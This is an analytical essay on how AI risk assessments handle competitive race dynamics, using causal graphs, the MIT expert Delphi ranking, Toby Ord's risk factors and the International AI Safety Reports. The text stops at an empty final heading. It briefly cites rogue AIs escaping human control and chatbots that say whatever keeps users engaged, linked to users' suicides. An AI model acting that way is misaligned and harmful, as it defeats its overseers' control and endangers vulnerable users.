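# Race dynamics as an upstream cause in AI risk assessment

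## Risk lists, upstream causes and the AI race

Race dynamics are the pressure on AI developers and states to move faster because they expect to lose something if a rival gets there first. People who assess the dangers of AI often include this pressure, usually as one entry in a list with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass unemployment and loss of control over an AI system. They score each entry separately for how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, then attend to the highest-ranked entries first.

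Competition fits badly into a list of risks. Unlike a cyberattack, a race between two companies to release similar products does very little damage until something else happens, such as one of them shipping a faulty model or leaving a server unguarded. But competition may make many of the other risks on the list more likely. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes a row for "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The harm in that definition comes from the unsafe systems. Experts scored the same row, one of 24, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

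An assessor can treat competition as a cause of the other risks on the list instead of as a separate risk. That can change the ranking and which remedy looks best. It can also mislead if competition affects the hazards less than people suppose, or if nobody can do much about it.

### Hazards, risk factors and upstream causes

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, defines a risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". A hazard, in the same glossary, is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. That is broad enough to let competition in, so a narrower sense is more useful here: a hazard is a process or event that can directly cause harm, such as misuse of a model or theft of its weights. (The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training; whoever has them can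 run a copy.)

A risk factor is a condition that raises the likelihood or impact of a risk without being the harmful event itself. The glossary's example is poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for malicious actors to obtain and misuse an AI system.

An upstream cause is a risk factor that does harm mainly by changing the probability or severity of several hazards. A broken lock on one laboratory door is a risk factor for theft from that laboratory and not much else. Competition is an upstream cause if it shortens testing, strains security and hurries military systems into use. Calling it one is therefore a causal claim, which could be false. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that competition often works through other mechanisms "rather than as a separate initiating event". They list effects on evaluation, access, safety margins, the timing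 of deployment and the willingness to coordinate, and say that an assessor has to establish each one in the setting at hand.

### Who races, and for what

Companies race for market share, the best staff and data, and the chance to set industry standards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists these as the rewards of being first and compares AI development to a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything.

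States compete for other prizes. *America's AI Action Plan* says that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that winning will bring economic competitiveness and national security. The US government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. Some people think the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, could come to dominate all the others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

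It is less clear whether China is running the same race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Officials in Washington can still feel the full pressure of a race even if China is not racing, because race dynamics depend on what an actor expects to lose.

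Expected loss also explains why people who dislike the race stay in it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. By September, OpenAI wanted someone to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). That month, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) explained why the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

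The definition of race dynamics above leaves open how racing affects safety. One possible result, usually called a "race to the bottom", is that competitors progressively cut precautions, standards or oversight to gain an advantage. Race dynamics could exist without this result, and whether they lead to it is a question for models and evidence.

### A small causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its purpose is to work out what an intervention would change. An arrow from X to Y means that if someone altered X and left the other causes of Y alone, the probability or size of Y would alter too. Here is a small one:

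```
fiercer competition → shorter testing → more accidents
fiercer competition → weaker security → more thefts of weights
```

Both lines in the graph start from competition. Competition leaves developers less time to test a model before release, and undertested models cause accidents. It also draws money and attention away from security, which makes the weights easier to steal. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. No arrow runs from testing to theft, so according to this graph, longer testing does not prevent theft.

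The graph could be wrong. For instance, a developer that fears a rival has a reason to guard its weights more closely, and if that motive were the stronger one, competition would reduce theft. Drawing the arrows forces the assessor to state such assumptions but doesn't prove them.

Testing time and security are mediators, or variables through which a cause acts. They offer another place to intervene. If regulators enforced a legal minimum testing period, competition could stay just as intense without causing more accidents through shorter testing. Real cases are more complicated, with several mediators and effects that feed back on their causes.

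Competition is also a common cause, meaning a variable that affects two or more others and so makes them vary together. Suppose, for illustration, that competition is fierce in half of all years and mild in the rest. In a fierce year, the probability of a serious accident is 30% and of a theft 40%. In a mild year, each is 10%. Within either kind of year, accidents and thefts are independent. Averaged over all years, the probability of an accident is 20% and of a theft 25%. If the two were also independent across all years, both would happen in the same year 5% of the time (0.20 × 0.25). The actual figure is 6.5%, the average of 0.30 × 0.40 and 0.10 × 0.10. In a year with an accident, the probability of a theft rises from 25% to 32.5%, because that year is probably a fierce one.

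Still, preventing the accident would not have prevented the theft. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about infrastructure, where several services can fail together because they share a weakness, or one failure can cause the next. The two patterns may look alike in a record of past failures, but they need different remedies, because a barrier between services helps only when failure spreads from one to another.

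A fuller graph would have many more arrows leaving competition. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would make war more likely, partly by speeding up military automation, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and by worsening the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They also expect the race to make humans more likely to lose control of AI altogether.

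The hardest distinction to make when using such a graph is between observing low competition and causing it. Suppose an analyst compares many markets for some risky technology and finds serious accidents in 30% of those with fierce competition but only 10% of those with mild competition. Reducing competition in a fierce market would not necessarily cut its accident rate by 20 percentage points.

Suppose, however, that half of the markets have a strict regulator, who keeps rivals out through licensing and also insists on long testing. The graph now needs an arrow from regulation to competition and another from regulation to testing. Four in five of the strictly regulated markets have mild competition, against one in five of the others. The accident rates are as follows:

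| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Strict regulator | 5% | 10% |
| Lax regulator | 30% | 35% |

These rates match what the analyst saw. The accident rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% in markets with mild competition and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 35% = 30% in markets with fierce competition. But reducing competition from fierce to mild in any given market, with its regulator unchanged, lowers the accident rate by only 5 points. Differences in regulation account for the other 15 points of the 20-point gap.

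When we observe mild competition, we are looking at markets where it already exists, along with whatever produced it. An intervention sets competition from outside, which removes the causal arrows running into competition and keeps those running out of it. Statisticians write P(accident | mild) for the observed probability and P(accident | do(mild)) for the probability after an intervention. In this example, P(accident | mild) is 10%, while P(accident | do(mild)), with every market made mild, is 17.5%. A policy to slow the AI race needs an estimate of the effect of intervening, but most data about competition are observational.

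### Three errors of a flat list

A flat list puts every row on the same level, with no arrows between them. The earlier example of accidents and thefts shows what can go wrong. Suppose competition is fierce and an accident or a theft would each cause 100 units of harm. Expected harm is the probability of an event times the harm it would cause, so accidents account for 30 units and thefts for 40, or 70 in total. If the small graph were right, making competition mild would reduce the total to 20.

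One error is to leave the upstream cause out. A list with rows only for theft and accidents has the correct total, 70, but a board that reads it will spend its money on theft and then on accidents, without asking about competition, the condition behind 50 of the 70 units. Much the same happens when a list includes competition but scores it only by the harm it does directly, because that row then scores near zero and ranks last.

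An assessor who notices this may make the opposite mistake and count the harm twice. Give competition a row with a score of 50, for all the harm it leads to, and it rises to the top of the list, which may be where it belongs. But the rows now add up to 120, in a world with 70 units of expected harm, because the accidents and thefts that competition causes also sit in their own rows. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the arithmetic. If the rows hold separate losses, with nothing counted twice, the expected total is simply the sum of the expected losses:

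E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

This holds even when the losses share a cause, so a common cause does not by itself make the total of a flat list wrong. But it does change the chance of several bad losses happening at once, as with the 6.5% above, and how an intervention affects the rows.

The third error is to value an intervention only by the row it is filed under. If the leading developers agree on a binding testing period, the agreement might relieve enough pressure to make competition mild. An assessor who files it under accidents will credit it with 20 units, the fall from 30 to 10, and miss the 30 units of theft it also prevents. The values of different interventions also do not simply add up. If a security programme has already reduced thefts to the level of a mild year, making competition mild is worth only the 20 units from fewer accidents. A large figure beside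 competition is not evidence that anyone can reduce competition at a reasonable cost.

### The 2023 overview of catastrophic risks

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), an influential early list from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, sorts the dangers into four sources. It lists the AI race as a separate source but also describes at some length how the race affects the other three. Malicious use is intentional, as when people use AI to build a bioweapon. The AI race is "environmental/structural", meaning that competitive pressures drive people to deploy AI unsafely although this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that build them. Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control, a danger internal to the technology.

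The race chapter covers both armies and companies. Its military example is a leader who believes that automating weapons carries a 10% chance of human extinction, but that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If defeat looks like the end of everything, the leader may accept the 10% risk. Companies face commercial pressure, since a developer who follows rigorous safety procedures will be slower than one who skips them. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that if AI ever caused an existential catastrophe (extinction or another disaster from which humanity could not recover), the most likely reason would be that people had failed to agree to end such races.

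In a late chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the four sources of risk can trigger and reinforce one another. A company in a race might save money on information security, so that one of its systems leaks to someone with bad intentions. In a causal graph, this is a path from the race, through an organisational failure, to malicious use. An assessor who scored the four sources separately and added the scores could count that one attack three times. Their survey is qualitative and does not add up scores in this way.

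In another of their examples, an arms race could make a loss of control more severe, whether or not it had become more likely, because the more powerful and more autonomous weapons in service would kill more people. They also described a loop in which racing developers build more capable models sooner, the faster progress adds to the competitive pressure, and everyone has less time to learn how to control them. A graph whose arrows all run one way, like the small one above, cannot represent this loop.

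## A ranking with the race as one of 24 AI risks

The 2023 overview of catastrophic risks described how a race contributes to other dangers but did not quantify them. In late 2025 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to score 24 AI risks, including competition between developers or states. Their report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ranks the risks in a flat list, with competition tied for first.

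### Where the 24 rows came from

The rows come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that much the same team had built earlier. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) copied entries from existing lists of AI risks, keeping close to the original wording. By the 2026 version, they had 1,725 entries from 74 documents. To categorize entries, they started with a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which has six areas such as misinformation and malicious uses. When entries didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again.

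The most common risks that didn't fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, their security, and "competitive dynamics or other failures of governance". The finished taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Competitive dynamics became subdomain 6.4, under socioeconomic and environmental harm, next to governance failure (6.5). The competitive dynamics subdomain contains about 1% of the entries, and 21% of the documents mention it.

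The race has a row in the ranking because other people had listed it as a risk. Slattery and colleagues knew that causes differ from harms, and they built two taxonomies for that reason. The Domain Taxonomy, with its 24 subdomains, covers hazards and harms. The Causal Taxonomy sorts each entry by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Neither taxonomy records that one entry can lead to another, and the team says the repository could not capture interactions between risks.

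Much of the repository's description of 6.4 also fits other rows. It covers companies that release error-prone systems to stay ahead, firms whose products cause pollution or misinformation as a by-product, and states that let AI conduct cyberattacks or spread propaganda on its own. Unreliable systems, environmental harm, misinformation, cyberattacks and propaganda each have a subdomain elsewhere. This overlap causes little trouble in the database because the team filed each entry under the single most relevant subdomain. But experts score each row by its description, so the same event can fall under two of the rows they score.

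### How the experts scored the race

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. This one had rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts scored only the risks they said they knew about. For competitive dynamics, 68 people claimed expertise; for the other risks, the number ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

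For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, looking five years ahead to 2030. Level 1 is negligible. Level 3, "substantial", could mean 1 to 99 deaths, and level 4, "severe", up to a million. Level 5, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or something less countable on that scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five levels, the mean severity is

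1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address them. These are the five rows with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | The same with mitigations | Experts claiming expertise |
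|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" here means AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

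Competition ties with two other rows on mean severity, but the experts gave it a somewhat lower probability of catastrophe. So they must have expected worse outcomes from competition than from the other two in the cases that fall short of catastrophe. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the rows could easily be due to chance.

Two rows that share a mean severity of 3.49 could also differ greatly in expected deaths, because mean severity does not measure expected harm. On this scale, a move from level 1 to level 2 adds one point, as does a move from level 4 to level 5, but the first is the difference between minor and more serious injuries, while the second could be the difference between a hundred thousand deaths and several million.

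With pragmatic mitigations, the probability of a catastrophe from competition falls by more than half. The probabilities for dangerous capabilities and weapons fall by about as many percentage points, but from a higher start. The researchers suggest that large falls may occur because experts find those risks easier to reduce, because mitigations are already under way, or because a risk that starts high has more room to fall. The last reason can't explain why the probability for competition, which started lower, fell by about as much.

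Perhaps the experts think the race is fairly easy to calm. One of them wrote that there are "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics". Developers could, for example, set up a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another. The same expert was less certain about states.

But the researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured an agreement that slows the race, and another strict testing rules that limit the damage without reducing competition. In a causal graph, the agreement acts on competition, while the testing rules act on a mediator. The 7% mixes the two, so it isn't an estimate of what slowing the race would achieve.

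All 272 experts, whatever their field, could also pick up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most over the next five years. Competition was not among the five most chosen, which were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of a shared reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

One reason may be that different people answered. The 3.49 came from the quarter of the panel who claimed expertise in competition, and the researchers warn that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. They also suggest that the severity scale may miss some of what experts care about. People thinking about harm may also picture a weapon before they picture the race that sped up its deployment, though the data don't test this.

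### What the experts were counting

For each risk, the researchers published three to five of the experts' written comments, chosen partly because they reflected patterns across several experts. The comments show how some experts reasoned but not how many reasoned that way.

Some experts scored the race by what it leads to. One changed their scores after concluding that unhealthy competition could be behind some "quite severe harm scenarios", and listed corner-cutting on safety, pressure to deploy, and the unwise pursuit of AI that improves itself. Another gave no probability to minor harm from competition because people had already died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. This expert considered competition a major reason chatbots say whatever keeps a user engaged. An expert scoring a different risk, loss of human agency, also cited suicides but attributed them to relying on AI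 for emotional support, so the same kind of death was used to support the scores of two risks.

Similarly, an expert on governance failure gave it a 40% probability of catastrophe, reasoning that it is "a direct cause of other harms, especially racing dynamics". By this reasoning, if a poorly regulated state rushed an autonomous weapon into service because it feared a rival, and the weapon killed a great many civilians, the deaths could count under weapons, competition and governance failure.

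Other experts followed the opposite rule. One scored lack of transparency only for the harm it does by itself, and gave it a low score because its bad effects "are better captured by follow-on risks". Yet lack of transparency, like competition, makes other harms more likely, because errors in opaque AI systems are harder to find and their developers are harder to hold to account. The definitions that the experts saw don't specify which rule to use, so one upstream condition can rank above another merely because the people scoring it counted more of its consequences.

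The race also affects the scores of other risks. An expert on discrimination still put the probability of severe harm at 20% with mitigations in place, partly because companies under competitive pressure might get around the rules. If the race slowed, that expert's score for discrimination should also fall.

### Comparing and adding the rows

Part of the score for competition is probably harm from AI weapons, so a government would be mistaken to conclude from the table that the two deserve equal budgets. The score also doesn't measure how much harm would remain if competition eased. A developer with no rivals might release some of the same faulty systems a year later. One expert, commenting on the row about unequal performance across groups, asked whether the survey was meant to measure "some notion of absolute harm" or a comparison with a world without AI. Estimating the benefit of slowing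 the race also requires a comparison, between a world with fierce competition and one with mild competition.

Adding the rows is worse. The probabilities of catastrophe for the three tied rows sum to 59.1%, which would be the chance of at least one such catastrophe if no two could happen together. If they were independent, the chance would be about 48%. If every catastrophe from competition or weapons were also a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, it would be 21.5%. The scores are consistent with all three figures. The more often experts counted one catastrophe under several headings, the more plausible the lower figures are. Adding expected losses would involve the same double counting as in the example of accidents and thefts.

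*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. In a footnote, the researchers warn readers not to infer a high probability that at least one of these catastrophes will happen. The survey did not assess that probability, and the researchers think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

They are less consistent about overlap. Their supplement describes the 24 categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, but Slattery and colleagues wrote that many risks in the same taxonomy span several domains. In the main text of the Delphi study, they acknowledge that some areas overlap or interact and that the taxonomy "forced distinct labels". An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for instance, plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so competition is not the only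 tied category with an unclear boundary.

The researchers also did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. The ranking reflects perceived danger, and they point out that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate might call for a different approach from a moderate one that is easy to fix. This matters a great deal for the race, because a board that ranks competition first still has to find something it can do about it. All of the probabilities may also be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

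The researchers come closest to treating competition as an upstream cause when they discuss who should deal with the risks. The experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In a race, a developer that spends time and money on precautions loses ground to its rivals, so it also has a reason to lobby for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation instead. The researchers conclude that both groups' safeguards could weaken together, instead of regulators stepping in where developers fall short. One of the experts similarly said that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation.

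This is the researchers' interpretation, and the panel did not score it. If they are right, the danger is hard to see in a list. Each row has separate ratings for the responsibility of developers and governance bodies, so a reader who sees two high ratings may think the risk has two independent safeguards.

### The case for a flat list

The documents in the repository covered an average of 8 of the 24 AI risk subdomains, and none covered all of them. Only 7% mentioned the risks of many AI systems interacting with one another, and about four in five did not mention competition. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, calls the repository especially useful for identifying neglected risks and emerging areas, such as competitive dynamics. Anyone working through the full list has to consider each subdomain at least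 once, whereas someone drawing a causal graph from scratch can easily forget a hazard, and the omission will not be visible in the finished graph.

Lists are also simpler than causal graphs. The experts in the Delphi study already had to consider up to 24 risks in two scenarios, along with the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 industries, and the researchers rejected finer categories because the burden would have been too great. A graph of 24 risks has 552 possible arrows (24 × 23), and somebody would have to defend each one as a causal claim. People who disagree about the arrows can still agree on a list. Two assessors may disagree about whether competition makes developers guard their models better or makes them careless, but both can accept that theft of a model's weights belongs on the list. A list also gives assessors common terms, which helps because, as Slattery and colleagues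 point out, one may use "privacy" for leaks of training data and another for freedom from government surveillance.

The other advantage is that an organisation can make someone responsible for each row. Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the subdomains as a checklist when they review a design, and that organisations document for auditors how they deal with each relevant one. MIT's business school presents the Delphi study to business leaders as a way to sort through risks that fall unevenly across organisations. A hospital, for example, could learn from the study that experts consider health care highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI, and could make one manager responsible for each. The hospital can't slow the race between AI developers. If competition has produced an unreliable diagnostic tool, the hospital has to catch the fault before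 the tool reaches patients, and a row marked "lack of capability or robustness" is more useful for that than an arrow from competition.

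## Assessments that separate risk factors from risks

The experts in the Delphi study scored competition as a risk because their list had no separate category for conditions that increase other risks. Some assessors do separate these conditions, called risk factors, from risks. The philosopher Toby Ord did so for threats to humanity's survival, and an international group of scientists did so for AI. The British government makes a related distinction between emergencies and slow-moving problems. Only Ord has tried to estimate how much a risk factor adds to the total risk.

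### Ord's existential risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Such a total is usually divided by direct cause, such as AI, pandemics or asteroids. Ord borrowed another approach from public health, where researchers sort the world's ill health by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. One can ask the same about anything that makes catastrophes more likely. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the idea, briefly defines such a factor as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a "security factor" as something that lowers it.

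Ord also gave the idea a formula. Let X be an existential catastrophe and f the level of the factor. The factor's contribution is the difference between the total risk at today's level and the total risk at the lowest level the factor could reach:

P(X | f = present) − P(X | f = minimum)

Ord's main example is war between great powers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he imagined pressing a button that would rule out any such war for a century. Pressing the button is an intervention, so the last term should be P(X | do(f = minimum)). Conditioning on peace would also pick up the effects of whatever caused it, such as strong international institutions, which could hold down other risks too.

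Ord guessed that the button would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

This puts factors and risks on the same scale. Ord's estimates were one in 30 for engineered pandemics and about one in a thousand for climate change. Ending great power war would therefore be worth half as much as ending the threat from engineered pandemics, and about 17 times as much as ending the direct threat from climate change. Ord wanted the comparison because people who worried about human extinction might not see someone trying to calm relations between China and America as an ally, even though they would welcome someone working on the tiny risk from asteroids.

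However, the one in 60 consists of catastrophes already counted in the list under AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons, so it does not belong there as another row.

The contributions of different risk factors do not have to add up to the total risk, because they overlap. Suppose that one kind of catastrophe can happen only if a war coincides with a collapse in public health, and that the risk of this is 2%. Preventing the war would remove all 2 percentage points, and so would preventing the collapse, so the two contributions add up to 4 points. Preventing both would still remove only 2 points, because preventing either one is enough to rule out the catastrophe.

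### Why the size of the other risk matters

Ord counts climate change as a risk, at about 0.1%, because it might conceivably destroy civilisation by itself. He also counts it as a risk factor, which he very roughly put at between 0.1% and 1%, because it strains governments and international relations, leaving less capacity for other problems.

Some people imagine the second effect as a double disaster, in which extreme warming coincides with a plague. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to make the numbers for this add up to much. Say there is a one in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord put the normal risk of that extinction at one in 10,000. The added risk is then

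1/20 × (10 − 1) × 1/10,000 = 0.0045%

Ord thought a less dramatic scenario might matter more. Ordinary warming could strain international institutions enough to raise the largest risks by a tenth. If the risk from engineered pandemics is one in 30 (about 3.3%) with that strain, it would be about 3.0% without it. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is more than 60 times the added risk in the double disaster.

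The same arithmetic applies to competition between AI developers. If racing made a very unlikely accident ten times as likely, the accident might still be very unlikely. A slight proportional increase in the probability of losing control of AI could do far more harm if that probability was already high. An assessor therefore can't judge a factor's importance only by how much it multiplies the probability of an outcome.

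### Two problems with the concept

Ord called the idea of risk factors a "dangerous observation". Almost anything people already value, such as better education, could plausibly lower existential risk a little, so people working on a neglected danger might use the concept to justify switching to a popular cause they prefer. A factor might be too small to deserve attention, or it might be very large but depend on so many things that one person's work would hardly change it. The race between AI developers could well be a factor of the second kind, since Ord's formula gives the value of eliminating the race entirely, which nobody has the power to do.

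The other problem is that the lowest level of a factor may not be the safest. Ord recognised in *The Precipice* that some variables raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another part. Competition may be one of them. Suppose that total risk is 12% when competition is fierce, 6% when it is moderate, and 10% when a single developer has no rivals to expose its mistakes. By the formula, fierce competition contributes only 2 points, the difference between 12% and 10%, but making competition moderate would lower total risk by 6 points. For a factor like this, an assessor needs to estimate the risk at several levels, including those a policy could bring about.

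### Later estimates for great power war

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. It estimates the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe within a century in two ways, and arrives at a range of 0.05% to 2%.

One assessment starts from past wars. Most wars are fairly small, but a few are enormous. Among 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war killed 8,000 people in battle, but the average is 334,000 because the Second World War alone killed almost 17 million. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to these data and found that any war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of ending in human extinction under the model. At that rate, 50 wars over the next hundred years would carry a risk of about 1.5%.

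The model behind the 1.5% figure may underestimate the danger. Its data leave out civilian deaths, and 19th-century wars fought with cannons and horses are a poor guide to wars fought with modern weapons. But a war that killed everyone would be more than a hundred times as large as any in the data, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. 80,000 Hours found this second objection more persuasive and judged the figure too high.

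The advisers' other route was to add up the risks weapon by weapon. They had estimated the existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over a century and attributed perhaps half of it, 0.005%, to escalation in a major conflict. They then supposed that biological weapons, AI, weapons not yet invented and conventional war would each add about the same, for a total of 0.025%, or one in 4,000. They widened the range to between 0.025% and 1%, then doubled it to allow for wars that humanity survives but that permanently change its future for the worse.

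Ord's 1.7 points falls inside the final range, but the two estimates measure different things. The later one covers only catastrophes that a war causes directly, whereas Ord's also includes the effects that the prospect of war has on other risks. If the direct risk is 0.05%, nearly all of Ord's 1.7 points must come through those other risks, but if it is 2%, the direct risk could account for the whole amount. The later estimate therefore can't confirm that great power war is an important risk factor, because it leaves out most of what would make it one.

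### International tension

80,000 Hours asked readers to imagine a "tension metre" for relations between great powers, and to consider how much more they would worry about the coming decades if it read high instead of low. Ord makes the same comparison using a button instead of a metre.

The Cold War shows why tension between great powers might matter even without a war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. Soviet leaders kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. Military accidents and false alarms were also more dangerous than in calmer times, because leaders were more likely to mistake them for attacks.

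Tension is the condition in this literature that comes closest to race dynamics between states. The advisers suggest that it could lead countries to neglect safety to develop technology faster. They also describe a loop in which leaders who fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage from AI may race to gain it first, the race makes relations worse, and worse relations make it harder to agree on precautions. Anyone who varies the level of tension in an assessment would therefore have to say whether they mean the tension that causes the race or the tension that results from it.

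The advisers judge a tense world to be "quite a bit" more dangerous, but they give no figure. It isn't certain that tension increases the risk from every hazard. For instance, states that fear an attack may put more money into defences, and some of those defences would also help against accidents.

### What to do with a guess

Ord's one-tenth is a guess that nobody will ever be able to test. We can't compare this century with a second one in which someone presses the button, and a forecaster's record of predicting elections a year ahead is weak evidence of their skill at predicting events that have never happened.

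A rough number can still be useful if the conclusion holds even when the number is far off. If Ord's figure for great power war is ten times too high, its contribution falls to about 0.17%, which is still more than his figure for the direct risk from climate change. The comparison with engineered pandemics is much less secure, because the two are level if great power war accounts for a fifth of existential risk instead of a tenth. A funder could reasonably rely on the first comparison but not the second, though both depend on Ord's figures for the individual risks, which are guesses too.

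### Competition in the International AI Safety Reports

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) made the same distinction for AI. It was the interim edition of a survey that followed from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, written by a large group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and broad effects on society, and added a separate class of "cross-cutting" factors, some technical and some societal. "Risk factors are distinct from risks", it said, and each societal factor increases "not one but several" risks, which makes the factors in this class upstream causes.

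Competition for market share comes first among the four societal factors. The others are that regulators struggle to keep up with the technology, that opaque systems make it hard to decide who is liable for harm, and that it is very difficult to track how people train and use AI models.

The assessment explains competition first in terms of costs. A leading model is very expensive to develop but fairly cheap to distribute to one more customer, so whoever has the best one can quickly take a large share of the market. That gives developers a strong incentive to build the most capable model at any cost. Countries could also compete with each other by offering AI companies lax regulation, which might fail to protect people at home or abroad.

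Bengio and the other writers used cautious wording throughout. They wrote that developers "may have limited incentives" to reduce risks, and they raised the race to the bottom as something that could happen. They did not estimate how much competition adds to any risk. They thought that methods for assessing AI risk were too immature for good quantitative analysis of either the risks or the risk factors.

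Giving the factors their own class solved the problem of where to put competition, but the class is a flat list, and its members affect one another. Regulators fall behind partly because the market moves fast, and by the time they close a gap in the rules, the fix may be out of date. According to the assessment, tracking also matters for establishing liability, so the fourth factor makes the third worse. Someone deciding which of the four to tackle would need to know how the factors affect one another as well as how they affect the risks.

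Market concentration is harder to place, because the interim edition treats it as a risk. If millions of people rely on a few models, a fault in one can do damage everywhere it is used at the same time. Yet the explanation of competition suggests that fierce competition can leave one or two companies with most of the market. Policies to reduce competition could also concentrate the market, for example if a government licensed only two developers. Such a policy would reduce a risk factor but increase a risk, and an assessor would have to estimate both effects to tell whether the policy was worthwhile.

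The chapter on reducing risks covers only technical methods, such as training models to be more reliable and monitoring them in use. Political, legal and social measures were considered equally important but left out of scope. Readers can therefore learn that competition affects many risks, but they won't find an assessment of anything that might reduce it.

### From risk factor to challenge

The first full edition, published in January 2025, moved this material from the chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management and renamed the factors "challenges". It classed competition as a societal challenge. Competitive pressure could lead companies to put less time and money into managing risks, and governments could do the same if they saw safety as a handicap against other countries.

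The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower scope, "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. Its chapter on risks has eight sections, ranging from cyberattacks to human autonomy, but none is devoted to competition or market concentration. The chapter on risk management opens with "technical and institutional challenges". The glossary defines "risk factor", but the term no longer heads a section.

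Competition therefore went from leading a class of societal causes to being one of the difficulties facing people who manage risks. Neither competition nor the risks were ever scored.

The change makes a difference to anyone drawing a causal graph. If competition is a challenge for risk management, it does harm through one mediator:

```
fiercer competition → weaker risk management → more harm
```

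This is probably the path most people have in mind, and it usefully identifies something a regulator could protect. But a risk factor can act along any path. For example, a race could still lead to war through military automation even if every weapon passed thorough tests. An assessor who treated competition only as a challenge for risk management would miss this path.

### Acute and chronic risks in Britain

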